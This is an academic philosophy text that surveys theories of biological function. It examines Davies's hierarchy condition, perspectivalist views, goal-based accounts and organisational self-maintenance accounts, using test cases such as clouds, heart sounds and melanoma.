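In *Norms of Nature* (2001), Paul Sheldon Davies argued that there is only one true theory of functions, a version of Cummins's. He therefore could not say, as Craver can, that clouds have a role in the water cycle but that the word "function" has other senses too. If Davies's theory gives clouds a function, then they have one in the only sense there is. Davies answered the liberality objection by arguing that a part can have a function only if it belongs to a hierarchical system, and he denied that the water cycle is such a system.

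### What Davies requires

Davies calls a part's function in such a system a *systemic function*. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, examines the theory in detail, and Davies (2014), in *Functions*, a review of a collection of essays, restates its main restrictions. Together they give four requirements:

1. **The part has the effect within the system.** This is close to Cummins's first clause, which requires the part to be capable of the effect there.
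2. **The effect contributes to some higher-level capacity of the system.** Cummins accepted any capacity that someone could analyse appropriately and adequately. Davies adds that the capacity must be at a higher level than the effect.
3. **The system is hierarchical.** Cummins's definition has no such condition. Davies uses it to do the work of the three measures of explanatory interest.
4. **The analysis specifies the mechanisms that implement the capacities.** Cummins asked for something similar in 1983, but his 1975 definition doesn't mention it.

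Davies agreed with the substance of Cummins's measures but found them too abstract. He asked in what respects the analysing capacities must be simpler than the analysed capacity and different in kind. He proposed looking at the system as a whole instead. He defined a hierarchical system as one that can do something at one level because of "organized capacities" at a lower one. If a system doesn't have at least two levels related in this way, the theory doesn't apply to it and its parts have no functions. Unlike Cummins's measures, which are matters of degree, this condition is either met or not.

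An organism easily meets the requirement that a system be hierarchical. Muscle cells contract, and their arrangement in the walls of the heart enables the heart to pump. Because the heart is connected to the blood vessels, its pumping enables the circulatory system to distribute nutrients, which helps keep the animal alive.

The condition has a good reason behind it, since analysing a capacity means taking it apart and, as Bourgeois points out, one can't take apart something that has no parts or stages. But this shows only that a system needs levels before anyone can analyse it functionally, not that the parts of every system with levels have functions.

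### Why is the water cycle only a cycle?

Davies calls the water cycle "a mere cycle". Brandon (2001), in a review of *Norms of Nature*, reports that Davies groups it with the seasons and contrasts both with the menstrual cycle, which he considers hierarchical. The idea seems to be that evaporation leads to clouds and clouds lead to rain, much as winter leads to spring, without the stages combining to produce a higher-level capacity. Davies says the same of the solar system. Uranus disturbs Neptune's orbit, but this is one planet pulling on another, and Davies denies that it is a function of Uranus.

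These verdicts do not obviously follow from his definition. The water cycle can keep soil moist because the sea gives off vapour, the wind carries it inland and clouds release it as rain. None of these processes could do this alone, and they have to happen in the right order. A cloud also has parts, droplets that collide and merge until they are heavy enough to fall. So one can describe the water cycle at three levels: the droplets, the cloud and the whole cycle. Being circular does not disqualify the process either, since blood also circulates.

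The comparison with the menstrual cycle doesn't help much, because its stages also trigger one another, through hormones from the brain and the ovaries. The most obvious difference is that the menstrual cycle helps an organism reproduce. But if that is why its parts have functions, Davies is relying on what organisms need, which his theory was supposed to avoid.

One could redescribe the solar system in a similar way. The planets' orbits keep their overall pattern for very long periods, partly because of how the planets are spaced and pull on one another. Uranus's pull on Neptune is part of that arrangement, so it seems to contribute to something the whole system does.

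Davies's treatment of salt makes his verdict on clouds even harder to defend. He accepts that salt dissolving in water is hierarchical "in some minimal sense", because what the molecules do explains what the salt does. He can therefore answer Millikan only because her example was clouds and not salt. Bourgeois infers that the bonds in a salt crystal would have the function of breaking when water molecules pull on them, or perhaps of holding the crystal together until the water arrives. Bourgeois thinks that clouds, if anything, seem closer to having functions than these bonds do. If molecules in a glass of water make a system hierarchical, droplets in a cloud should too.

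### Levels and organisation

Davies regards Craver's view as overlapping his own, but their requirements differ. Craver's concerns how the parts within a mechanism are organised, so a part can have a role in a single mechanism whether or not that mechanism belongs to a larger one. Davies requires a relation between levels, in which the capacities of the parts together give the system a higher-level capacity.

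In practice, anything that meets Craver's requirement should also meet Davies's. A mechanism does something as a whole because of what its organised parts do, which is nearly how Davies defines a hierarchical system. The two accounts disagree about clouds only because Davies declares the water cycle a mere cycle, and Craver's account includes no such exception.

Davies's condition may also be the weaker of the two. It mentions "organized" capacities, but Davies seems to set a low standard for organisation if dissolving salt can meet it. The molecules of a gas pressing on the walls of its container are at a lower level than the gas, but they can swap places without affecting the pressure. Craver can therefore argue that the pressure is close to an aggregate and that the molecules have no mechanistic role in producing it. If Davies allows functions in a glass of salt water, it is unclear how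 he could deny them in the gas.

Davies and Craver also differ about what a function ascription should contain. For Davies, the heart's function is an effect, such as pumping blood, that contributes to a capacity of the circulatory system. Craver would also want the ascription to explain how the heart's position, size and timing enable it to make this contribution.

### Is making noise a function of the heart?

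The circulatory system is hierarchical and makes noise, so the hierarchy condition alone doesn't exclude thumping as a function of the heart. Davies therefore adds that not every effect of a system is a *systemic* capacity. As Bourgeois reads him, a capacity is systemic only if every level and every part of the system contributes to it. The capillaries presumably make no sound. The noise comes from the heart, the arteries and the blood, which Davies describes as "a small aggregate of noisemakers" that happens to lie inside the circulatory system. So making noise is not a function of the heart relative to the circulatory system.

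However, Davies grants that "at worst" his theory allows the heart to have the function of making noise in a different system, made up of the noisy parts, as long as the noise contributes to a higher capacity. If heart sounds help a doctor make a diagnosis or a baby fall asleep, the heart has that function relative to a system that includes the doctor or the baby.

If the noise does nothing further, Davies could say that the higher capacity is the circulatory noise as a whole, to which the heart's thump contributes. Then the heart has the function after all, at least if one analyses the noise as a physiologist would, with valves closing in a particular order. Alternatively, he could require the circulatory noise to contribute to something else. That would exclude useless noise, but Bourgeois observes that the theory would then define functions by their contribution to some special end. Davies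 would also have to say where the chain of contributions stops, which is the problem Cummins had raised for Hempel.

A more general weakness of the rule that every part must contribute is that one can always redraw the system to leave out the parts that don't. A pigeon's ovary doesn't help it fly, so by this rule flying is not a systemic capacity of the whole pigeon. One can instead call it a capacity of the pigeon's flight system, which includes the wings, the breast muscles and whatever else contributes to flying. This is harmless, but one can construct a system for making noise in the same way.

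Bourgeois describes this as a circle. We identify the circulatory system as the parts that help circulate blood, and then identify circulating blood as what that system does. Bourgeois doesn't think the circle is necessarily vicious, but it does little to restrict functions. Cummins had already said that what belongs to a system depends on the analysis. Davies's rule helps settle which system a function belongs to, but it rarely shows that an effect is not a function at all.

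### Selected effects as systemic functions

Critics of Cummins usually recommend the selected-effect account instead. Davies replied that selected-effect functions are themselves systemic functions, a claim he had made in the subtitle of *The Nature of Natural Norms* (Davies 2000). His argument treats a whole population as the containing system and its capacity to evolve as the analysed capacity. Applied to Garson's zebras, it would go like this:

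1. A population of mostly plain zebras has the capacity to become mostly striped.
2. The population has two relevant components, the striped zebras and the plain ones. It changes because the striped ones leave more offspring.
3. One can then analyse the striped zebras to find out why. Their stripes deter biting flies.
4. So deterring flies is a systemic function of the stripes, relative to the population's capacity to evolve.

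This is also their selected-effect function. One could continue the analysis to find the functions of the cells that produce the stripes.

Davies also argued that biologists have to identify a trait's systemic functions before they can look for its selected effects. Brandon illustrates this by imagining a completely alien form of life. If every specimen we met were malfunctioning, we would have no basis for working out what its organs were supposed to do.

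But systemic functions do not need selection. Davies imagines a population in which random changes cancel out the effects of selection for several generations. One can still explain how the population stays the same and assign functions to its components in that explanation.

Glenn Parsons, in another review of *Norms of Nature*, says that the population argument is compatible with keeping both concepts, which seems right. Zoologists need a word for whales even though whales are mammals. Similarly, even if every selected effect is a systemic function, biologists may have good reasons to distinguish the systemic functions that explain why a trait spread from those that don't.

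To get rid of selected-effect functions, Davies therefore needed to show that they can't do what their defenders want. One of his arguments was that they can't account for malfunction. Selection favoured a type of heart that pumps, so a heart that can't pump doesn't belong to that type, and it can't fail to perform a function it doesn't have. Parsons replies that selection could favour hearts for pumping as long as many of them pumped, so a heart could belong to the type without being able to pump. Davies thought that nothing in nature malfunctions. In his view, we call a heart defective because we have seen many hearts pump and expected this one to pump too. Parsons was disappointed that Davies did not develop this suggestion further.

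Treating populations as systems also makes the liberality objection worse. The plain zebras are a component of the population too, and the population became striped partly because flies landed on them. So relative to the population's capacity to evolve, a plain coat has the function of letting flies land. Davies tells us to look at the more successful animals, the striped ones, to find what contributed positively to the change, but nothing in his theory prevents us from looking at the plain ones.

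Davies seems to have accepted a result of this kind. The philosopher Mohan Matthen raised the case of the narwhal, a whale with a long, unwieldy tusk that presumably evolved because it attracts mates but that also slows the animal down. According to Bourgeois, Davies admitted that slowing the animal could be one of the tusk's functions. Narwhals with very large tusks may have lost fights over mates, and this check could help explain how the population reached an equilibrium. Bourgeois finds it at least as strange to say that a trait's function is to select against itself as to say that its function is to slow the animal.

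### How many unwanted functions remain?

The hierarchy condition does not exclude diseases. The spread of melanoma has many levels, from proteins to whole organs. The marrow cells have the function of preparing organs for the cancer, relative to the body's susceptibility to it. Bourgeois adds the example of a broken leg, which would have the function of keeping the animal still.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, make the same complaint about Cummins, Craver and Davies. They argue that even if functions occur only in hierarchical systems, these accounts can't adequately separate functions from harmful or irrelevant effects, or from contributions that are useful only by accident.

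In *Function and Teleology*, Garson suggests a defence for Cummins. He argues that if functional analysis is just a style of explanation, it is no objection that one can apply it widely. Nobody thinks conceptual analysis is too liberal because one can analyse any concept. Garson adds that the objection would succeed if function ascriptions were meant to mark off a special type of system. Davies can't easily use this defence, because his hierarchy condition is meant to do that.

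The reviewers disagreed about how well the condition works. Parsons thought Davies's constraints eliminated every counterexample he considered. Brandon thought they helped in some cases, but that Davies still had to accept a great many functions because so much of the world is hierarchical. Brandon's assessment is more convincing, since one can replace an excluded example with another that has more obvious levels.

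Davies conceded that his restriction does not prevent functions from proliferating, because even simple natural objects have molecules that give rise to higher-level capacities. "Some may take this as an objection, but I do not," he wrote. For him, to say that functions are everywhere is largely to say that hierarchical systems are everywhere.

This is consistent, but it gives up much of what the restriction was meant to achieve. Davies said that a theory of functions must provide "principled grounds" for distinguishing functions from mere capacities. His theory does so once someone has specified a system and a capacity, but it does not explain why biologists call pumping a function of the heart and do not call helping a cancer to spread a function of marrow cells.

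Davies also insists that systemic functions are real. The heart's function is relative to a capacity of the circulatory system, but Davies points out that hearts would contribute to that capacity even if there were no minds. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks relative functions must be imaginary. But marrow cells would also contribute to the spread of melanoma if there were no minds, so a contribution can't be a function just because it is real.

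## Letting investigators' interests choose the capacity

Cummins, Craver and Davies all let the person giving the explanation choose which capacity to analyse. They then added requirements about organisation or levels, but the spread of melanoma meets those as easily as blood circulation does. Some philosophers reply that we should stop looking for further requirements, because the choice of capacity is up to the investigator. On this view, called perspectivalism about functions, a part has a function only relative to a capacity that someone sets out to explain. For people who want to know how oxygen reaches the tissues, the heart has the function of pumping blood, and there is no further fact about which of its effects is its real function. Whether making noise is also a function of the heart depends on whose interests count.

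### Anyone's interests

The most permissive version lets any individual choose the capacity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Cummins this way, though he hoped his measures of explanatory interest would exclude trivial analyses. On its reading, the heart functions as a pump relative to circulation and as a noise maker relative to the capacity to make sounds, and neither is its genuine function in an absolute sense. In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo calls an explanatory perspective "thin" if it depends only on the purposes of one or a few people. For example, someone who wants to illustrate a distinction can treat a lamp as a computer whose output always matches its input.

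On this version, making noise is a function of the heart for anyone who wants to explain the noise. If one person says that the heart's function is to pump and another says that it is to make noise, they do not contradict each other, because they have different capacities in mind, and both can be right once they specify them.

Letting investigators' interests choose the capacity hardly restricts functions, since anyone can create a new one by asking a question. It also means that things gain and lose functions as people's interests change. Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, quotes three complaints that John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter made in 1987: we assume that hearts would have had their function even if we had never existed to take an interest in them, some effects that interest us have nothing to do with function, and some functions do not interest us.

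Winning adds a dilemma. If what counts as interesting depends only on scientists' states of mind, the theory relies on their intuitions to separate functions from other effects and doesn't explain how they do it. If there is a more objective standard, the perspectivalist has to say what it is, and that standard, rather than scientists' interests, restricts which effects count as functions. Winning instead locates the perspective in the organism, so investigators' interests play no role. Even organisms without nervous systems respond to some details of their surroundings and ignore others, and a part works properly if it meets the standard that the organism itself enforces.

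### The concerns of a discipline

Valerie Hardcastle defended a less arbitrary version in 1999 and 2002. As Garson describes it, a part's function is its contribution to a phenomenon that interests a *research community*. Coelho Mollo calls such perspectives "thick", because they include a community's theories, methods, standards and explanatory aims. On this view, a biologist who analysed the circulatory noise for fun would not give the heart a new function.

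On Hardcastle's view, one theory of function can serve every discipline, and each discipline supplies the capacity to be analyzed. This differs from the claim that each discipline needs its own theory, with evolutionary biologists, say, using selected effects and neuroscientists using causal roles. In *How to be a function pluralist*, Garson calls that claim between-discipline pluralism and rejects it.

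Physiologists who study circulation want to explain how blood transports materials, so for them thumping is not a function of the heart. But cardiologists have long studied how the valves produce heart sounds, because unusual sounds can reveal disease. If a discipline's settled concerns include everything it regularly explains, then thumping is a function of the heart for cardiologists. Yet cardiologists treat the sounds as signs of how well the heart is working and don't call thumping one of its functions.

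The same problem arises for diseases, since whole disciplines study them. Garson's pest toxicologists are good evidence against Hardcastle's view, because their unusual interests do not lead them to ascribe unusual functions. A defender could limit a discipline's concerns to what it takes the organism to be *doing*, not everything that happens in the organism's body. But the defender would then have to explain that difference, and appealing to interests again would not help.

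On this version, two physiologists can contradict each other about an organ's function, because they are trying to explain the same capacity. People from different disciplines may only seem to disagree. Fagerberg and Garson describe a cardiologist who says that the heart's function is pumping and a pulmonologist who says that it is bringing nutrients to cells. On the view they describe, neither is more right than the other. The heart's function is a "concertina" of activities, and practical and explanatory concerns influence which one someone mentions.

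This is convincing for feeding cells and pumping, because the heart feeds cells by pumping. Thumping isn't a step in that process. So one can accept that the cardiologist and the pulmonologist are both right without accepting that thumping is also a function.

### Craver's perspectivalism

In 2001 Craver let investigators choose the activity at the top of a hierarchy of mechanisms, and in a 2013 paper he called his view perspectivalism and drew out its consequences. Coelho Mollo illustrates it with a laptop. Someone who wants to know how the laptop computes will divide it into parts such as transistors and memory, while someone who wants to know how it gets rid of heat will divide it into power sources, fans and the components that become hot. Both divisions capture real causes in the machine. The parts and their activities exist whatever anyone wants to explain, but how we group them into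 mechanisms depends on which capacity we choose to explain.

Craver is more sceptical about purposes. He wrote that the causal structure of the world "does not ground talk of goals, purposes, and preferential states". On his view, there is therefore no fact, independent of our perspectives, about what a heart is supposed to do or whether it is malfunctioning.

Craver holds that making noise is a function of the heart for people who want to explain the noise, as long as the heart helps to produce it. Coelho Mollo considers Craver's perspectives thick, in which case one person's whim may not be enough. Two investigators who start from different capacities don't contradict each other. But if one of them insists that pumping, or thumping, is the heart's true function whatever anyone wants to explain, Craver would say that this is false. A defender of selected effects thinks the two could be arguing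 about the heart, while Craver thinks they could only be arguing about which question to pursue.

The difference between thin and thick perspectives matters when something goes wrong. Suppose you press the "a" key and your word processor displays an "s". From a thin perspective, one could say that the computer failed to follow the usual rule, or that it correctly followed a strange one. According to Coelho Mollo, a scientific community's shared aims and methods can exclude most of the strange rules, so thick perspectives allow for error even if purposes aren't part of the causal structure of the world.

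### Searle's thumping heart

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle argued that functions depend on what people value. He thought biologists could discover that the heart's function is to pump blood only because they already assumed that survival and reproduction have value. If we thought it most important to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better. If we valued death and extinction above all, cancer's function would be to kill people sooner. In Searle's view, nature contains only causes, and part of what we add when we call something a function is a set of values.

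Valuing something is different from wanting to explain it. An oncologist can spend a career explaining how melanoma spreads without valuing its spread. Searle can therefore deny that marrow cells have the function of preparing organs for the cancer, since nobody values the result. Hardcastle and Craver cannot deny it as easily, because many people want to explain how the cancer spreads.

Pest toxicologists help people kill insects, yet they don't say that an insect's organs have the function of absorbing poison. Searle could answer that functions depend on the value survival has *for the organism*, and some of his wording suggests this. But whether survival is good for a beetle doesn't seem to depend on whether we want it dead, so this answer would make functions depend much less on our values than he claimed.

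### Weber: relative but objective

Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, published in 2017, replies that Searle and Cummins both infer too much from the fact that functions are relative. Weber treats a function ascription as a relation between four things:

F(X, G, S, φ): in system S, part X has the function of φ-ing, relative to goal state G.

X is the part, S is the containing system and φ is something that X does. Weber calls G a "goal state" for want of a better term, and it need not be anybody's goal. It can be any state, activity or capacity of the system that depends on what the part does. The ascription is true if and only if S's having G depends on X's φ-ing, though usually on other things as well. Different choices of G and S then give the main kinds of function in the literature:

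| Goal state (G) | System (S) | Kind of function that pumping is |
|---|---|---|
| Blood circulation | The cardiovascular system | Causal-role function |
| Fitness, or the capacity to survive | The whole mammal | A contribution to the animal's present prospects |
| The fitness that caused selection to favour hearts in the mammal's ancestors | The whole mammal | Selected-effect function |

If nobody specifies G, even implicitly, the ascription has no truth-value, just as "the function of X is to regulate blood glucose" is neither true nor false until someone says what X is. Weber thinks this could explain why biologists who agree about all the other facts sometimes disagree about functions, and cites the paper by Germain and colleagues on the ENCODE dispute, in which the two sides may have had different goal states in mind.

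Once G is specified, nobody's interests or values appear in the formula. Circulation depends on pumping whether or not anyone cares about circulation. If no one valued survival, it might not be worth knowing what contributes to it, but the heart would still contribute to it.

This reply works only if the dependence is itself objective. Weber allows it to take several forms. The heart's pumping causes the blood to flow. Together with the vessels and the blood, it also helps make up the circulatory system's capacity to transport oxygen, which it does not seem to cause. Fitness may depend on pumping in a third way, which metaphysicians call grounding and which explains without being causal. For example, the sentence "Socrates is pale" is true because Socrates is pale. Searle accepts that causes exist independently of minds, and Weber sees no reason to treat these other relations differently.

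Searle might still ask what the word "function" adds to a description of these relations. Weber answers by comparing it to the word "cause". If we already know that Billy shattered a window, saying that he caused it to shatter adds nothing. But "cause" is useful for generalising about shattering, pushing and scraping, and "function" is similarly useful for generalising about many kinds of part and dependence.

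The formula revives the problem of substitutes. A patient on dialysis no longer depends on their kidneys to regulate the blood, yet the kidneys still seem to have that function. Weber acknowledges this problem but leaves it for another occasion. Cummins raised much the same problem for Nagel with his example of the left kidney.

Weber responds to the liberality objection by accepting that all these functions exist, even if there are infinitely many. Weber borrows the philosopher Philip Kitcher's point that only a tiny fraction of the truths in any field are scientifically significant. Which ones are significant depends on the discipline and its questions. Interests therefore determine which functions are worth knowing about, not which functions exist. In *Causal Role Theories*, Weber again proposes to treat functions as objective features of organisms while keeping a version of Cummins's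 account, using "a somewhat different understanding of the interest-relativity of functions".

On the 2017 account, making noise is a function of the heart with respect to the circulatory noise, and this is true even for people who would never ask about it. If two investigators specify the same system and goal state but still disagree, at most one of them is right. For Weber, then, ascriptions that scored badly on Cummins's measures can be true even if they are pointless.

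That is reasonable for noise, but it doesn't work for melanoma. The cancer's spread depends partly on marrow cells, and this is well worth knowing, so a lack of scientific significance can't explain why biologists would hesitate to call contributing to the spread a function of the cells. Weber suggests, without insisting, that a goal state should be fairly stable, but a person's susceptibility to cancer can last for decades. So Weber can answer two of Bigelow and Pargetter's complaints, because on this account functions don't depend on us and many of them interest nobody. Their complaint that some effects interest us without being functions remains.

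### Are levels relative too?

Craver combines perspectivalism about functions with the claim that mechanisms really are organised into levels. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that these positions are incompatible:

1. To describe a mechanism, one has to decide which inputs and outputs of its parts matter, and this means ascribing functions to the parts.
2. Parts that act on one another are at the same level. This follows from a principle of Craver and Bechtel's, that causes never run between levels.
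3. Once one level is settled, the components of its parts belong to the level below, and the wholes that the parts make up belong to the level above.
4. So the levels depend on the functions one ascribes. If the functions depend on a perspective, the levels do too.

One objection to the first step is that we can often find the parts of a thing before we know what it does. Someone who had never heard of clocks could still pick out the gears, chains and weights in a grandfather clock. The paper replies that they could just as well divide it into left and right halves, or into metal and wood, and that we have a reason to prefer the gears only when we treat the clock as a timekeeper rather than a doorstop or an ornament. But Simon's rule, that boundaries should go where interactions are weakest, favours the gears over the halves whatever the clock is for, since a gear turns as a unit.

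The paper also gives a neuroscience example in which two hierarchies conflict. In ordinary synaptic firing, one neuron releases chemicals that bind to the next neuron and change its electrical activity. The two neurons act on each other through these chemicals, so they are at the same level. In *ephaptic coupling*, a group of neurons generates an electric field, and the field affects when another neuron fires. Chiang and colleagues (2019) observed slow waves of activity spreading through hippocampal tissue that had been cut to block synaptic signals. They used a computer model to show how an electric field could explain the spread.

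According to the paper, the field is at a higher level than the neurons that generate it, because it depends on their coordinated activity. But the field acts on the target neuron, so the field and the target are at the same level. Suppose the two neurons in the synapse are also involved in ephaptic coupling, where the second belongs to the group that generates the field and the first is the field's target. The two neurons are then at the same level relative to synaptic firing but at different levels relative to ephaptic coupling.

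It isn't clear that the example works. Neurons are not parts of an electric field as muscle cells are parts of a heart. Electric currents in the neurons produce the field, which sounds like causation. If it is, Craver and Bechtel's principle would put the neurons and the field at the same level. The paper also notes that a single neuron could both help to generate the field and respond to it, and so be at two levels at once. This could happen within one perspective, so the problem may come from the principle that causes never cross levels rather than from perspectivalism.

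Even if the example works, it shows only that levels are relative to what one is explaining. The paper concludes that levels are not objective, but Weber would call this the mistake Searle made about functions. Two neurons could be at the same level relative to one phenomenon and at different levels relative to another, and both relations could be facts about the brain.

The argument would still cause problems for the hierarchy condition Davies proposed. If one can identify the levels only after choosing a capacity and ascribing functions, the levels cannot help decide which capacities are suitable.

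### What people ask and what is true

An investigator's interests could determine which question to ask without determining which answer is true. The paper on levels mentions the ancient physician Galen, who thought that the heart moved clean blood past blood carrying waste, and so took the wall in the middle of the heart for a filter. William Harvey thought of the heart as a pump and identified what its muscles contribute. The paper uses this example to show how a function ascription guides the search for parts. But Galen was mistaken, not merely looking at the heart from another perspective, because blood does not pass through that wall in a healthy adult, whatever the investigator wants to explain.

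Garson and Craver agree that once the capacity is chosen, the facts settle what a part's function is. Even Searle says that we *discover* the heart's function once we have the relevant values.

The liberality objection still applies despite this agreement, because an oncologist's interest in marrow cells is as serious as a physiologist's interest in the heart. Either something about the capacity itself explains why biologists ascribe a function in the physiologist's case but not in the oncologist's, or the distinction rests only on their habits of speech.

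## Conditions on the capacity: goals, self-maintenance and sensitivity to loss

Biologists treat the heart's pumping differently from what marrow cells do for a melanoma, and the simplest explanation is that pumping is good for the body and the cancer is not. Several philosophers have tried to turn this thought into an exact condition on the analysed capacity, one that a system meets or fails regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Weber's formula leaves the goal state open, and these philosophers try to specify it.

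### Contributing to a goal

Christopher Boorse, who published an influential criticism of Wright in 1976, kept Nagel's idea that functions serve goals. On his account, a part's effect is a function if it contributes causally to a goal of a goal-directed system that contains the part.

Boorse needed a notion of goal that does not require a mind. According to Mossio and colleagues, defenders of this approach took one from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, particularly a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. Roughly, a system has a state as its goal if it tends towards that state and corrects for disturbances that would push it away. A thermostat does this for room temperature. An organism shivers when it is cold and looks for food when it is hungry. Such corrections tend to keep it alive long enough to reproduce, so survival and reproduction are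 its goals.

This condition handles the cases that Craver's and Davies's proposals could not. When marrow cells prepare the lungs for cancer, they work against the patient's survival, so preparing the lungs in this way is not one of their functions in the patient. Toxicologists who want to kill insects should still recognise the usual functions of insect organs, because the insects' goals don't depend on what the toxicologists want.

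Boorse distinguished functions that a part *performs* from functions that it *possesses*. Mossio and colleagues quote him as saying that the boundary is vague and depends on "how often or consistently the function gets performed". The heart's noise contributes to survival only when it helps a doctor to make a diagnosis, so Boorse can say that it performs a diagnostic function on those occasions without conceding that the heart has one.

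The account has more trouble with lifeless systems. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whichever way you push it, so it seems to have the bottom as its goal, and the sides of the bowl seem to have the function of returning it there. The philosopher Mark Bedau argued in 1992 that the cybernetic test can't separate organisms and artefacts from physical systems that merely settle into an equilibrium. Some philosophers accept part of this result. In *Teleology*, Matthew Tugby suggests that the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be goal-directed, and that if they are, it is appropriate to ascribe functions to their parts; clouds would then have the function of making rain.

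Bedau also argued that harmful behaviour can count as functional under the test. Someone addicted to a drug may find a new supplier whenever the old one disappears, which is the kind of correction the test requires. A tumour that grows back after treatment may pass the test too. If so, the marrow cells regain their function relative to a system made up of the tumour and the tissues it recruits.

John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, whose complaints about interests Weber only partly answered, proposed in 1987 to do without goal-directedness. They held that something has a function when it gives the creature a propensity to survive better in its natural habitat. A propensity is a standing tendency, so a single lucky rescue does not create a function. But Mossio and colleagues endorse McLaughlin's objection that, for any effect of a trait, one can imagine a situation in the creature's habitat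 where that effect would help. Even a slight tendency to help is enough for a function. In a habitat with doctors, a noisy heart gives its owner slightly better prospects than a silent one would, so on this account making noise is a function of the heart.

### A list of biological goals

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has tried to repair the goal account by listing the goals. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, define a function as a regular contribution, by a type of trait, to the goals of organisms. They recognise four goals:

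- survival;
- development;
- reproduction; and
- helping others, who may be offspring, relatives or even members of other species.

Unlike Boorse, they don't require whatever contributes to a goal to be goal-directed itself. They think that being part of a goal-directed system is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a function. The marble is no longer a problem, because it isn't an organism and has none of these goals.

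The word "regular" excludes lucky accidents. Dong and Piccinini imagine someone whose headache sends them to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. The headache saves their life, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches. One can treat heart sounds similarly. The heart thumps as regularly as it pumps, but only a tiny fraction of the thumps help anyone to survive, so thumping is not a function. It could become one if doctors or their machines listened to everybody's heart all the time.

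Dong and Piccinini themselves use a harder case. Neurons transmit signals and give off heat, and Dong and Piccinini say that on their account only the signalling is a function, because the heat is incidental. But a resting human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, which helps keep the body at the temperature it needs. This heat contributes regularly to survival, so by their definition warming the body is a function of neurons. They could accept this, or reply that animals do not have neurons *in order to* keep warm. But to explain why animals have neurons for signalling and not for warmth, they would probably have to appeal to natural selection, which they wanted to avoid.

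The goal of helping others creates a different difficulty. Zebras' muscles regularly keep lions alive, but feeding lions is not one of the muscles' functions. Dong and Piccinini say that organisms expend energy and resources in pursuing their goals, and zebras use theirs to escape from lions. This is a sensible answer, but it requires a way to tell what a particular organism is pursuing, as well as a list of goals. Boorse's cybernetic test was meant to provide a way to tell.

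*Teleological Functions* (Piccinini 2021) addresses another gap, which the philosopher Elselijn Kingma had pointed out. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because a poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little to the organism's goals in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini explains the difference by trade-offs. A runner's body diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, which need it more urgently, whereas no such need explains why the poisoned stomach is idle. A contribution to a goal therefore has to happen at the right rate, which depends on what else the body needs to do.

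Capraru (2024), in *Teleological functional explanations*, combines goals with selection, adding to the selected-effect account a subordinate clause about contributing to goals so that it ascribes "neither too many teleofunctions nor too few". This repairs a rival to Cummins's account, though, and does not help anyone who wants an account of functions that doesn't appeal to history.

### Closure and self-maintenance

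Mossio and colleagues ask what keeps a system in existence. They think that goal accounts go wrong by looking instead at how the system behaves when something disturbs it. Their simplest example is a candle flame. Burning wax produces the flame, and the flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns more wax to vapour and draws in fresh oxygen. If the flame stopped doing these things, it would go out. They call this circular dependence *organisational closure*. It gives the flame something like a goal, because the flame must do certain things to continue to exist.

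But nobody ascribes functions to the parts of a flame, so closure is not enough. A system must also be *organisationally differentiated*, which means that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. A living cell, for example, makes a membrane that keeps its chemicals concentrated and DNA that serves as a template for replacing its proteins. A trait T of a system S with organisation O then has a function if and only if:

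1. T contributes to maintaining O;
2. O exerts constraints under which S produces and maintains T; and
3. S is organisationally differentiated.

The heart meets all three conditions. Its pumping helps keep the body alive, the living body maintains the heart, and many other organs contribute in other ways. Oxygen meets the first condition but not the second, because an animal's body doesn't make the oxygen it breathes. Mossio and colleagues therefore call oxygen *useful* to the animal but not functional.

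On their account, the heart's noise can sometimes have a function. An organism can maintain itself in simpler or more complex ways, which they call regimes. A trait's primary function is its contribution in the most basic regime that produces and maintains it, and its contributions in more complex regimes are secondary functions. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, and holding up spectacles may be a secondary one. The heart's primary function is to pump blood, and making noise may be a secondary function if doctors use the sound to keep people alive. Where there are no doctors, the noise doesn't help to maintain anything, so it has no function. This seems better than the propensity account's answer, because it also explains why pumping is the heart's primary function.

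The spread of melanoma undermines the body's maintenance, so preparing the lungs for cancer is not a function of marrow cells. Clouds are harder to exclude. In a note, Mossio and colleagues allow that the water cycle may maintain itself but deny, without explaining why, that it is differentiated. Yet the cycle produces clouds, rivers and lakes, which are distinct structures in different places, and each helps keep the water moving in a different way. It is also doubtful that the flame is undifferentiated, since heating, vaporising and drawing in oxygen look like three contributions. They reply that the flame's chemical components all contribute to a single pattern, the flame itself. But whether one sees a single pattern or several parts, such as a hot zone, a pool of melted wax and a current of air, seems to depend on how closely one looks.

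The account can also be too strict, as reproductive organs show. They do nothing to maintain the animal that has them, and in Cummins's example of the salmon they contribute to its death. Mossio and colleagues accept that such organs have no function with respect to the individual. They suggest that individuals belong to a larger self-maintaining system, such as a lineage, that produces them and that they help to continue. They admit that they have not yet worked out a theory of such systems.

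### The gas leak and the panic attack

Mossio and colleagues present their account as consistent with Wright's, which says that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Boorse had objected to Wright with the example of a gas leak in a laboratory. The gas knocks out any scientist who comes to seal the leak, so the leak continues. Releasing gas therefore explains why the leak is still there, and by Wright's definition it is the leak's function, which is absurd.

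Garson revived this argument in *Against Organizational Functions* (2017). He targets theories on which a trait can get a function by contributing to an organised system and so to its own persistence. He argues that these theories face a liberality objection of their own, and that three ways of avoiding it fail. Selected-effect theorists can say that nothing selected the leak for releasing gas, but someone who relies on present self-maintenance can't.

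Taken literally, the gas leak does not satisfy the three conditions, because a laboratory doesn't produce leaks in the course of maintaining itself. But Garson also gives an example from inside an organism. A panic attack makes people more nervous and alert to danger, which makes another attack more likely, so panic disorder tends to entrench itself. The disorder is a *dysfunction*, even though a living, differentiated body produces it.

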